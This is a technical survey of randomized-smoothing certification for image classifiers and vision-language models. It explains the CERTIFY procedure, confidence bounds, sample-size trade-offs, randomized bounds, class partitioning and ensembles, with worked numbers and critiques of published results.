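# Reducing the sampling cost of randomized-smoothing certification

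## The standard certificate and what it costs (2019)

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no small change to an input can alter a classifier's answer. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with neural networks of any architecture and size. However, the standard form of the method runs the network about 100,000 times on noisy copies of an image to certify that image, while an ordinary prediction takes one run.

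An attacker can usually make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Many defences that withstood the attacks of their day later failed against stronger ones, so a failed attack does little to prove that a defence is secure. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's answer. Size usually means the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the list of pixel changes.

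Such a proof bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but it doesn't show that the current answer is right, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. A misclassified image can therefore be certified, and so can an image that an attacker has already altered.

### From noisy votes to a radius

The construction starts from a base classifier f, which is an ordinary network. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often on noisy copies of x, each made by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The true probability that f gives this class under the noise is p_A.

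Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for g, and Li and colleagues a stronger one, but both understated how robust g is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact expression. If p_A is above one half, g gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. For a sense of scale, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could move one pixel through all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

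Among all classifiers that return class A with probability p_A around x, the proof finds the one that returns A least often around a perturbed input x + δ. An argument in the style of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal tests, shows that this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It returns A around x + δ with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Within that radius, every other classifier with the same p_A therefore also returns A more than half the time.

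A slightly more general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class. The standard procedure replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which makes the two formulas agree. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the votes not cast for the top class usually go to a single rival, so this simplification tends to lose little.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy ones, which leaves p_A too low to certify a radius. Taking more samples doesn't help, because sampling only estimates p_A. The usual remedy is to train the network on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Standard smoothing correctly classified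 and certified 45.4% of test images at radius 0.5 with noisy training, and 0.2% without it.

### The CERTIFY procedure

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noise samples. Each sample is a noisy copy of the input and the base classifier's prediction for that copy. Their procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows.

1. Draw n₀ noise samples and count the answers.
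2. Take the most frequent class as the guess for the top class.
3. Draw n fresh noise samples and count how many of them, k, return the guessed class.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound L on the true probability of that class from k and n.
5. If L is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The default settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and a failure probability α of 0.001.

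The fourth step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the smallest probability p at which the chance of k or more successes in n trials is at least α. Software usually computes it as the α-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1). Over repeated draws of the noise, the bound L exceeds the true probability at most a fraction α of the time. Whenever it does not, the theorem guarantees that the returned radius is valid.

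The procedure uses separate samples to choose the class because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the class was fixed before the count began. Suppose that two classes each have a true probability of exactly one half. For either class, named in advance, the chance that L lands above one half is at most α. If the user names the winner after looking at the counts, a lucky run for either class produces a false certificate, and the chance can rise to 2α. Choosing the class with separate samples avoids this problem and adds only 100 samples, a thousandth of the main sample. If the first round picks a class that is not the top class, the procedure will almost always abstain, because that class has a true probability of at most one half and L will almost always fall below the threshold.

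The user must also fix n before the first draw, because the bound assumes a set number of trials and a count has a different distribution if sampling stops when the result looks favourable. Someone who computes the bound at 1,000 samples, dislikes the result and computes it again at 10,000 has taken two chances of error, each of up to 0.001. Someone who recomputes it after every sample, with no limit on n, will eventually get a bound above the true value with probability 1, by the law of the iterated logarithm. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes how fixing n wastes samples both when n is too large and when it is too small. Ten samples may be enough to show that an input almost certainly can't be certified, but the procedure still draws the other 99,990. Or 100,000 may be too few, and the user has no allowed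 error probability left for a second attempt. Stopping rules that let n depend on the data need a different kind of bound.

### What more samples buy

This example compares an input on which 80% of the noise samples agree with one on which all of them agree, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The chance of n successes in n trials is pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives the bound for full agreement, L = α^(1/n).

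| Noise samples n | L at 80% agreement | Radius | L at full agreement | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7585 | 0.701 | 0.99312 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.7874 | 0.797 | 0.99931 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.7961 | 0.828 | 0.99993 | 3.81 |

If p_A were known to be exactly 0.8, the radius of the first input would be 0.842. A thousand samples certify 83% of that radius, and ten thousand certify 95%. The last 90,000 samples, nine tenths of the total, add 0.03 to the radius.

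Going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 adds 1.35 to the second input's radius, more than ten times what the first input gains, and the radius has no apparent upper limit. This is because Φ⁻¹ is nearly flat in the middle and very steep close to 1. At σ = 1, lowering the bound from 0.800 to 0.799 reduces the radius by 0.004, while lowering it from 0.999 to 0.998 reduces it by 0.21. So the certificates that depend most on the sample size are those for the inputs the network classifies most consistently. Even for these inputs, the radius grows slowly with more samples. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ requires roughly 10⁵ samples. The exact figure from the formula is about 218,000, and all of the samples must agree.

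As a result, CERTIFY cannot return a radius above 3.81σ at the default settings. In the published ImageNet results for σ = 0.5, where the limit is 1.91, the smoothed classifier is correct and certified on 29% of images at radius 1.5 and on none at radius 2.0. With σ = 1, the share at radius 2.0 is 19%.

When the vote is close, whether the procedure abstains depends on the sample size. The guessed class needs about 55% of the votes to avoid an abstention with 1,000 samples, and about 50.5% with 100,000. Majorities this narrow give only tiny certified radii.

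When the classifier gives every noisy image the same label, lowering the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million exactly doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. That matters when a certificate already takes 100,000 samples, but it is a modest increase for a thousandfold improvement. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on certificates that involve no sampling, objects that even a 0.1% chance of error rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes significantly more noisy images. The objection that some chance of error always remains is harder to answer than the one about sample counts.

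### The bill

With the default settings, one certificate takes 100,100 forward passes (runs of the network on one input), nearly all of them to determine the radius. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, and 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a 110-layer network. Predicting the smoothed classifier's answer without certifying a radius takes only 100 samples and 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure then abstains on 12% of images.

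Certification is still slow on newer hardware, partly because the networks have grown. In 2026, Lin and colleagues timed the standard procedure on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre card, at 9.8 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds on ImageNet, where their classifier was a vision transformer. The noise samples are independent, so, as Cullen and colleagues note, a user can spread them over as many cards as are available, and each card needs only enough memory for the model. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

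Slow certification is a problem for researchers evaluating large datasets. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate from the 110-second figure that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500, and according to *LipNeXt* most later evaluations have used 1,000 or fewer. Slow certification is also a problem for anyone who wants a certificate at the moment of use, in a vehicle, a robot or a speech recogniser, often on a small device that cannot run many copies in parallel. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, Lin and colleagues measured 691 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

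### One radius or the largest radius

The number of samples an input needs depends on what the user wants to know. There are two tasks, which the literature does not always distinguish.

In the fixed-radius task, the user picks a radius r before sampling and asks whether the input is robust at r, which means testing whether p_A exceeds the threshold Φ(r/σ). Voráček calls this setting by far the most common in the robustness literature. In the radius-estimation task, the user wants the largest radius that the data can support for each input. CERTIFY is designed for radius estimation, but it also solves the fixed-radius task by comparing its radius with r.

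The number of samples needed depends heavily on which task is being done. Let σ = 1 and r = 0.5, so that the threshold is 0.691. For an input with full agreement, 19 samples are enough to certify this radius, because 0.691 to the power 19 is below 0.001. For the input with 80% agreement, 200 samples are enough. Inputs close to the threshold need far more. If p_A is 0.70, it takes about 28,000 samples to have an even chance of certifying the input. In radius estimation, the input with full agreement still gains from more samples after 100,000, while inputs near the middle have little left to gain. A large saving reported for one task is therefore almost no evidence of a saving on the other.

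The fixed-radius task has a second kind of error, rejecting an input that is robust at r. The standard practice sets α and n but does not control this error rate. Voráček shows that the rate becomes extremely small for inputs away from the threshold. With 1,000 samples, for instance, the chance of a mistake in distinguishing a true probability of 0.5 from 0.4 is about 2 in a billion. This is the strongest sign that using 100,000 samples for every input is more than most decisions require.

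### Scores for a whole test set

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard summary metrics. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong answers and abstentions as zero. In the paper's experiments, a ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.5 reached an ACR of 0.800 on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 42.2% at radius 1.0.

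Certified accuracy suits the fixed-radius task, while average certified radius (ACR) suits radius estimation. ACR gives extra weight to easy inputs with large radii, whose certificates shrink most when the number of samples, n, falls. A method that uses fewer samples can therefore have little effect on certified accuracy at a small radius but noticeably lower ACR.

Published certified accuracies are approximate because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns the observed accuracy into a lower bound. For 500 images, with α and the correction's own error rate both at 0.001, it subtracts about one percentage point. They considered the difference negligible and left the correction out of their main results. Reporting the uncorrected accuracy is reasonable as long as no conclusion depends on a difference of that size.

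### Whose error rate

CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, meaning that for each input, the probability of a false certificate is at most α. The only randomness is in the noise the user draws, so the guarantee holds wherever the input came from, however unusual it is, and even if an adversary picked it. Certifying 50,000 images at α = 0.001 would produce at most 50 overstated radii on average.

A marginal guarantee bounds the error rate only on average over inputs drawn from some distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) offers a guarantee of this kind and is explicit about its limits. The average is over both future inputs and the random choice of the calibration set, the sample of inputs used to tune the method, so an unlucky calibration set can push the error rate above α. Rare classes can also have higher error rates than the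 average. At the paper's default tolerance of 5%, the guarantee would still hold if every certificate in a class that makes up 5% of the inputs were false and all the others were sound. Unlike the pointwise guarantee, it also assumes that future inputs, before any attack, resemble the calibration set.

### Comparing cheaper methods

Against this baseline, a cheaper method has to answer for the forward passes it saves, the radius it loses and the guarantee it keeps.

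Forward passes are a better unit than seconds, which vary with the GPU and the network. An ensemble of k networks uses k passes per noise sample. The count must also include every pass needed to produce the answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification decision on ImageNet from 1,950 passes to one, but they still use 50 passes to choose the label, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51, a 39-fold reduction rather than a 1,950-fold one. Their baseline also used 2,000 samples, not 100,000. Passes made in advance, for calibration or for training a substitute model, count too, although they add little per input when a user certifies many inputs.

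For radius estimation, the loss is the drop in ACR or in individual radii, with the base classifier and σ held fixed. Otherwise, a better network can offset the drop caused by a smaller sample. In the fixed-radius task, the loss consists of robust inputs that the method fails to certify.

A method keeps CERTIFY's guarantee only if it still bounds the chance of a false certificate for each input separately, at the same α. Some methods do this with far fewer samples. Others save samples by averaging over inputs or replacing the confidence bound with an approximation, and so give a different guarantee.

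## Drawing fewer samples for every input

The simplest way to reduce sampling is to run CERTIFY with a smaller n on every input, which works because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for any n fixed in advance. With n = 1,000, a certificate takes 1,100 forward passes instead of 100,100. The guarantee still holds for each input at the same α, and the only loss is a smaller certified radius.

Researchers have drawn fewer samples for every input since 2019. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that this loses too much certified radius for the time it saves, and chooses a separate sample size for each input instead. *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?* (Seferis, Kollias and Burton, 2023), however, found that the average certified radius (ACR) falls surprisingly little even with 100 times fewer samples. *Estimating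 the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) derived a formula for the loss and estimated it at about 20% of the radius for 10 to 100 times fewer samples.

### A formula for the lost radius

The Clopper-Pearson bound has no closed form, so Seferis and colleagues approximate it. They first replace the binomial distribution of the vote count with a normal distribution. On average, the lower bound L then lies a fixed number of standard errors below the true probability:

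L ≈ p_A − z √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).

For α = 0.001 they set z = 3.29, which is the value for a two-sided interval. A one-sided bound like L needs only 3.09, so the formula makes the margin about 6% too wide.

To turn L into a radius, they use an approximation to Φ⁻¹ that Haim Shore published in 1982:

Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135) / 0.1975.

At p = 0.8 this gives 0.839, against an exact value of 0.842. Substituting L for p and keeping only the first-order terms gives the expected radius with n samples, R_n, as a share of the radius with unlimited samples, R_∞:

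R_n / R_∞ ≈ 1 − 0.135 h(p_A) z/√n,

where

h(p) = [p^−0.365 (1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5 (1 − p)^−0.365] / [p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135].

Seferis and colleagues treat h as nearly constant when p_A is above 0.8 and set it to 12.14. This leaves

R_n / R_∞ ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n.

The result doesn't depend on σ or p_A, so the same ratio applies to every input and to the average over a test set, as long as almost all inputs have p_A above 0.8. Histograms for several published CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers give some support for this assumption, since p_A is close to 1 for most inputs. If p_A were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the factor would be 2 instead of 1.64.

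With α = 0.001, the formula predicts that 100,000 samples certify 98% of the ideal radius, 10,000 samples 95%, 1,000 samples 83% and 100 samples 46%. By a similar argument, if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, certified accuracy at any radius falls by at most z/√n, or about 10 percentage points at n = 1,000. Seferis and colleagues measured smaller drops, averaged over radii.

### Where the formula holds and where it fails

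For the earlier example's input with 80% agreement, the formula gives the same percentages as the exact Clopper-Pearson bounds at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. This is partly luck, because h is 12.6 at p_A = 0.8, slightly more than the assumed constant, and the oversized z offsets the difference.

Over the whole range, h is far from constant. It is 10.0 at p_A = 0.9, 11.8 at 0.99, 20.6 at 0.999 and 40.5 at 0.9999, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is why the input with full agreement keeps only 65% of its radius when n falls from 100,000 to 1,000, rather than the 84% the formula predicts.

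Both approximations break down when p_A is close to 1. When every noise sample returns the same class, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal approximation puts L at exactly 1, which would mean an infinite radius. Shore's expression never exceeds 5.06, while Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit. Seferis and colleagues state that p_A must not be too close to 1, but in their histograms most inputs have values near 1. Their certificates are unaffected because the experiments use the actual Clopper-Pearson bound, but their forecasts are least accurate for the inputs that contribute most to the ACR.

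### The measured loss

Seferis and colleagues used the classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released to certify every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image at α = 0.001. The table gives the average radius for three of their seven sample sizes, and the loss relative to the largest sample size.

| Data and noise level | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Loss at 1,000 | Loss at 100 |
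|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% | 45% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 56% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 56% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 51% |

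On CIFAR-10, "about 20%" fairly describes the loss of radius from a tenfold cut in samples, but a hundredfold cut from 10,000 samples reduces the radius by nearly half. The loss depends mainly on the final number of samples, n, so the size of the cut is the wrong figure to quote. By the formula, a hundredfold cut reduces the radius by 16% when n goes from 100,000 to 1,000, and by 51% when n goes from 10,000 to 100.

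The ImageNet rows are harder to interpret. When the sample count drops from 10,000 to 1,000, an input with full agreement loses 23% of its radius, and other inputs with p_A above 0.7 lose no more than that. An average loss of 30% is therefore too large for a tenfold cut. In their text, Seferis and colleagues say the ImageNet comparison starts from 100,000 samples, which fits the numbers better than the column heading does. The value 0.602 also looks wrong, because it is 28% above the radius they report for 500 samples, while the other two ImageNet rows rise by about 10% over the same step. If the baseline was 100,000, using a hundredth of the samples on ImageNet shrinks the radius by roughly a quarter to a third, which is more than the headline figure but still a reasonable trade-off for many users.

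The algorithm published by Seferis and colleagues picks the top class from the same samples it uses for the bound, whereas CERTIFY picks it from 100 separate samples. Adding that separate round would increase the number of samples by only 1% when n is 10,000, but would double it when n is 100.

Seferis and colleagues also use the formula to predict how much more sampling would help. A user draws a small sample, computes the radius, solves for the p_A that would produce it, and predicts the radius for a much larger n. If the predicted radius is too small even with unlimited sampling, there is no point in continuing. They suggest profiling a classifier with as few as 100 samples per input and extrapolating from those. The extrapolated radius carries no guarantee, but a user who continues can obtain a guaranteed radius by computing the certificate from fresh samples only.

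### Vision-language models

Savings matter more when each run of the model is slow. A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and may need a second or more to write an answer. It also returns sentences instead of classes, so its answers can't be counted as votes directly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model, called an oracle, to sort the answers. The oracle may label each answer harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's possible actions, or group answers that mean the same thing. The procedure adds noise only to the image, so the certificate covers changes to the image and not to the prompt.

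The oracle makes mistakes, and the paper handles them for the case of two answer types. Suppose that the oracle mislabels a share ε of the answers, with ε below one half, and that this share is the same for both types. If p is the true probability of a harmless answer, the oracle reports "harmless" with probability

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

Solving for p turns a lower bound L_q on the reported probability into a lower bound on the true one, (L_q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.05 and L_q = 0.90, the corrected bound is 0.944. The correction always raises a bound that is above one half, so a user who doesn't know ε can skip the correction and still have a valid certificate.

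That result depends on the oracle's errors being symmetric, which is a strong assumption for a language model acting as a moderator. If an oracle labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless but never labels a harmless answer as harmful, and only 40% of the answers are harmless, it will label 52% of all answers as harmless. With enough samples, the procedure then certifies a harmless majority that doesn't exist. The certificate is easier to justify as a statement about the oracle's labels, because the model and the oracle together form an ordinary classifier, to which the standard theorem applies without any assumption about errors.

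The paper also restates the formula for the average radius under weaker conditions. It now requires most inputs to have p_A above 0.7, rather than 0.8 as in the 2024 version, and no longer assumes an even spread. Dropping that assumption is a smaller change than it seems, because the earlier derivation already worked for any spread above 0.8. Lowering the threshold makes the approximation less accurate. At p_A = 0.7, h is 18.7, and an exact calculation for 1,000 samples gives a loss of about 25%, while the approximation predicts 17%.

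The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an openly available vision-language model, on a set of harmful prompts, with Gemma 2 as the oracle and σ = 0.5. On average, the radius with 100 samples was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and about half of the radius with 10,000. The formula predicts 56% and 49%. Certified accuracy was only about 10% lower with 100 samples than with 1,000. A second model, Llama 3.2, followed the same pattern.

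Graphics cards can process many noisy images in one batch. On four A100 cards, certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 samples, 2.8 seconds with 100 and 38 seconds with 1,000. A single ordinary prediction takes close to 1.6 seconds. Batching reduces the wait but not the computation, so a service that already fills its batches with other users' requests would gain nothing.

### A randomized bound

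The Clopper-Pearson bound does not make full use of the samples, which matters more when there are so few. A count from n samples can take only n + 1 values, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and the chance of error can equal α exactly for only a few values of p_A. For all other values it is lower. The difference is greatest when p_A is near 1, because the bound never exceeds α^(1/n), which is 0.933 for n = 100 and α = 0.001. For an input with p_A above 0.933, the chance of a false certificate is therefore zero, and the allowed error α goes unused.

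Voráček uses up the allowance by adding a random number, an idea that goes back to a 1950 paper by Stevens. After counting k votes for the guessed class, the user draws W uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

L = inf{p : P(X > k) + W · P(X = k) > α},

where X is the number of successes in n trials with success probability p. With W = 1 this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for k votes. With W = 0 it is the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. Other values of W give something in between, so the randomized bound is never below the standard one.

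Its error rate is exactly α for every p_A strictly between 0 and 1. For a given p_A, let a be the count for which P(X > a) ≤ α < P(X ≥ a). The bound is always too high when X > a, never when X < a, and when X = a only if W falls below (α − P(X > a))/P(X = a). The error rate is therefore P(X > a) plus P(X = a) times that threshold, which equals α. Voráček also uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to prove that no other valid bound is better at ruling out values below the true p_A.

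Suppose that all 100 of 100 noise samples agree. More than 100 successes is impossible, so the condition reduces to W p^100 > α, and L = (α/W)^(1/100). At α = 0.001 and σ = 1, this gives:

| W | L | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the standard bound) | 0.9333 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.9397 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.9550 | 1.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.9772 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 or less | 1 | unlimited |

A typical draw of W = 0.5 adds 0.05 to the radius. With that draw, 90 unanimous samples do as well as 100 with the standard bound. At n = 100,000, the same draw adds only about 0.025. These gains are modest but require no extra forward passes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, Voráček found the clearest improvement at the largest radii, where the standard curve of certified accuracy drops abruptly.

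When W falls below α, as in the last row of the table, no probability p satisfies the condition, so the bound becomes 1 and the procedure certifies an unlimited radius. This happens to one in a thousand unanimous inputs, whatever the value of n. The guarantee still holds, because it allows false certificates at that rate, but an unlimited radius is useless to anyone who has to act on the certificate. In a test set with 250 unanimous images, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets an infinite radius, which makes the ACR infinite too. A user can avoid this by, for example, treating every W below 0.01 as 0.01. Raising W can only lower L, so the certificate remains valid, and in this example the radius can't exceed 2.00.

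The guarantee also requires that the user draw W only once. Each redraw adds another chance of error, as does recomputing an ordinary bound after taking more samples. For an input with p_A = 0.95 and n = 100, all 100 samples agree with probability 0.0059. A single W then gives a false certificate with probability 0.169, so the overall probability of a false certificate is the permitted 0.001. A user who draws W ten times and keeps the smallest value raises this to 0.005, five times α. For an input with p_A = 0.9999, redrawing without limit produces a false certificate about 99% of the time. Redrawing W is more tempting than resampling the noise because it requires no model evaluations. Fixing W in advance, or deriving it from a published random seed, prevents redrawing.

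### Spending α on fewer classes

The other way to get a larger radius from the same samples is to use the distribution of the losing votes. When they are spread over many classes, the more general formula, which uses the runner-up's probability p_B, gives a larger radius than CERTIFY. That radius can be positive even when p_A is below one half, where CERTIFY must abstain. The difference can be substantial at high noise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 1, Voráček reports an ACR of 0.61 with this formula and 0.50 with the standard one.

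The user now needs an upper bound on p_B as well as a lower bound on p_A, and doesn't know which class is the true runner-up. A cautious solution is to compute a bound for every class, using the Bonferroni correction to divide α equally among them. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, each bound has a failure probability of one in a million, which makes the intervals wider.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, use a class-partitioning method that groups classes to reduce the number of bounds.

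1. Draw n₀ noise samples and note the most frequent class and the second most frequent.
2. Put all other classes into one group.
3. While the group has more votes than the second class, take out its most frequent member and treat that class separately.
4. Draw n fresh samples and compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for each separate class and for the group, each with failure probability α/c*, where c* is the total number of bounds.
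5. Use the highest of the upper bounds as p_B.

The upper bound for the group also holds for each class in it, because no class can be more probable than the whole group. The fresh samples serve the same purpose as in CERTIFY. On ImageNet, c* is usually between 3 and 5.

For instance, suppose that the first 100 samples give the top class 45 votes and three others 20, 15 and 8, with the remaining 12 scattered among other classes. The group starts with 35 votes, more than the runner-up's 20. Taking out the class with 15 votes leaves the group with 20, so the procedure stops with four bounds. If 10,000 fresh samples split in the same proportions, the certified radius is about 0.31σ. Dividing α among all 1,000 classes gives 0.29σ, while CERTIFY abstains.

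Voráček had used a simpler method, splitting α between the top class and the second most frequent class in the sample. Delattre and colleagues reject an even split as invalid and give a counterexample in which the intervals fall short of their stated coverage. Their objection applies if the user picks the top class from the same samples used for the bounds. Two bounds are enough if the user first picks the top class from separate samples, as in Delattre and colleagues' own algorithm. The upper bound rises with the vote count, so the bound for the rival with the most votes is at least as high as the bound for the true runner-up. A false certificate then requires an error in the bound for the top class or the bound for the true runner-up, and each error has probability at most α/2. In the example, this split also gives about 0.31σ, so the choice between the two methods makes little practical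 difference.

Delattre and colleagues tested class partitioning with n = 10,000 on both data sets. At high noise, where votes scatter, it certified about as many CIFAR-10 images as the full Bonferroni correction and more than the standard bound. At low noise, the standard bound did slightly better because class partitioning divides α among three bounds instead of one. For a unanimous input, which has no losing votes to offset this, the radius at n = 10,000 falls from 3.20σ to 3.16σ. The gains were somewhat larger on ImageNet, where dividing α among 1,000 classes is most wasteful.

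## Ensembles and sampling in stages (2021)

A larger sample or a sharper bound improves only the estimate of p_A. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, raised p_A itself by averaging the outputs of several networks. Each noise sample then requires one forward pass per network. To reduce the computation, they evaluated only part of the ensemble when its first members agreed, and they tested one preset radius in stages, stopping once the answer was clear. The staged test also works with a single network, and it accounts for most of the reduction.

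### Why averaging raises the top-class probability

A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. The ensemble averages the logits of its k members and returns the class with the highest average. The members share an architecture and a training method and differ only in their random seeds. The ensemble is itself a base classifier, so CERTIFY and its guarantee apply unchanged.

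The margin is the top class's logit minus a rival's. A noise sample counts for the top class when its margin over every rival is positive. Horváth and colleagues split the margin into two parts. The training part is the margin on the clean image, which varies from one training run to the next. The noise part is the change that added noise makes to this margin, and it averages about zero.

Suppose that one of these parts has variance v in a single network and correlation ζ between any two networks. The average over k networks then has variance

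(1/k²)(k·v + k(k − 1)·ζv) = v·(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

Averaging therefore multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, which falls towards ζ as k grows. The version published in 2022 estimated ζ from 50 small ResNet-20 networks at σ = 0.25, and found it to be about 0 for the training part and 0.82 for the noise part. Networks trained with different seeds make independent errors on a clean image, but the same noise pattern shifts their outputs in much the same direction.

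The earlier input with 80% agreement has a true radius of 0.842σ. If the noise part follows a normal distribution and the clean margin stays the same, the radius is inversely proportional to the noise part's standard deviation.

| Networks k | Variance left, training part | Variance left, noise part | p_A | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.84σ |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.815 | 0.90σ |
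| 10 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.821 | 0.92σ |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.823 | 0.93σ |
| no limit | 0 | 0.82 | 0.824 | 0.93σ |

Unlike taking more samples, using an ensemble can lengthen the true radius by reducing noise, but only modestly. At a correlation of 0.82 between networks, the gain is at most about 10%, however many networks are used.

The training part differs in that a trained network's clean margin is the same for every noise sample. Averaging several networks brings this margin closer to the training method's average, which helps if a single network's margin would have been below that average but hurts if it would have been above. If the training part's standard deviation is half that of the noise part, about two thirds of single networks have a radius between 0.34σ and 1.34σ for the example input, and about 5% favour the wrong class. About two thirds of ensembles of ten have a radius between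 0.75σ and 1.09σ, and almost none favour the wrong class. However, if the average network is wrong about an image, an ensemble is wrong more consistently, and CERTIFY may give the wrong label a larger radius.

For one randomly chosen image, Horváth and colleagues calculate that going from one network to 50 increases the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times more samples increases it by 28%. Less noise can explain only a small part of the 191%. The rest comes from the training part, which their calculation treats as if it varied with every noise sample. The figure therefore overstates the gain a user should expect from replacing one typical trained network with an ensemble.

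They checked the model on 100 images with 1,000 noise samples each. It fitted closely at σ = 0.25 and less closely at σ = 1, where the noise is too large for the networks to respond to it linearly. They also derived a bound from Chebyshev's inequality that does not assume a normal distribution. The bound moves in the same direction as the model, but for the 80% input it is too loose to be informative.

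### The measured gain

On CIFAR-10, Horváth and colleagues compared ensembles of ten ResNet-110 networks with single networks chosen by accuracy on separate images. They used three training methods. Gaussian training only adds noise to the images. Consistency training also penalises a network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of one image. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples. The table gives the ACR for one network and for ten.

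| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.450 → 0.541 (+20%) | 0.535 → 0.648 (+21%) | 0.532 → 0.607 (+14%) |
| Consistency | 0.546 → 0.583 (+7%) | 0.708 → 0.756 (+7%) | 0.778 → 0.809 (+4%) |
| SmoothAdv | 0.527 → 0.560 (+6%) | 0.707 → 0.730 (+3%) | 0.844 → 0.855 (+1%) |

The paper reports a consistent gain of 5% to 21% over the best ensemble member, but three of these nine gains are below 5%. On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks gained between 5% and 11%. The gains are largest with Gaussian training, probably because the other training methods already make a network's predictions steadier under noise, which leaves less variance to remove.

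Certified accuracy also rose. With σ = 0.5, the share of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified and certified at radius 1.0 went from 22.0% to 29.8% with Gaussian training and from 36.0% to 38.6% with Consistency training.

A few networks provide most of the benefit. The variance ratio can also be written as ζ + (1 − ζ)/k, so k networks achieve 1 − 1/k of the possible reduction, whatever ζ is. Three networks achieve two thirds of it and five achieve four fifths. The measured gains in ACR are close to these shares. For Gaussian-trained ResNet-20 networks at σ = 0.25, the ACR is 0.434 with one network, 0.486 with three, 0.500 with five, 0.510 with ten and 0.517 with 50. Three networks give 63% of the gain from 50, and five give 80%.

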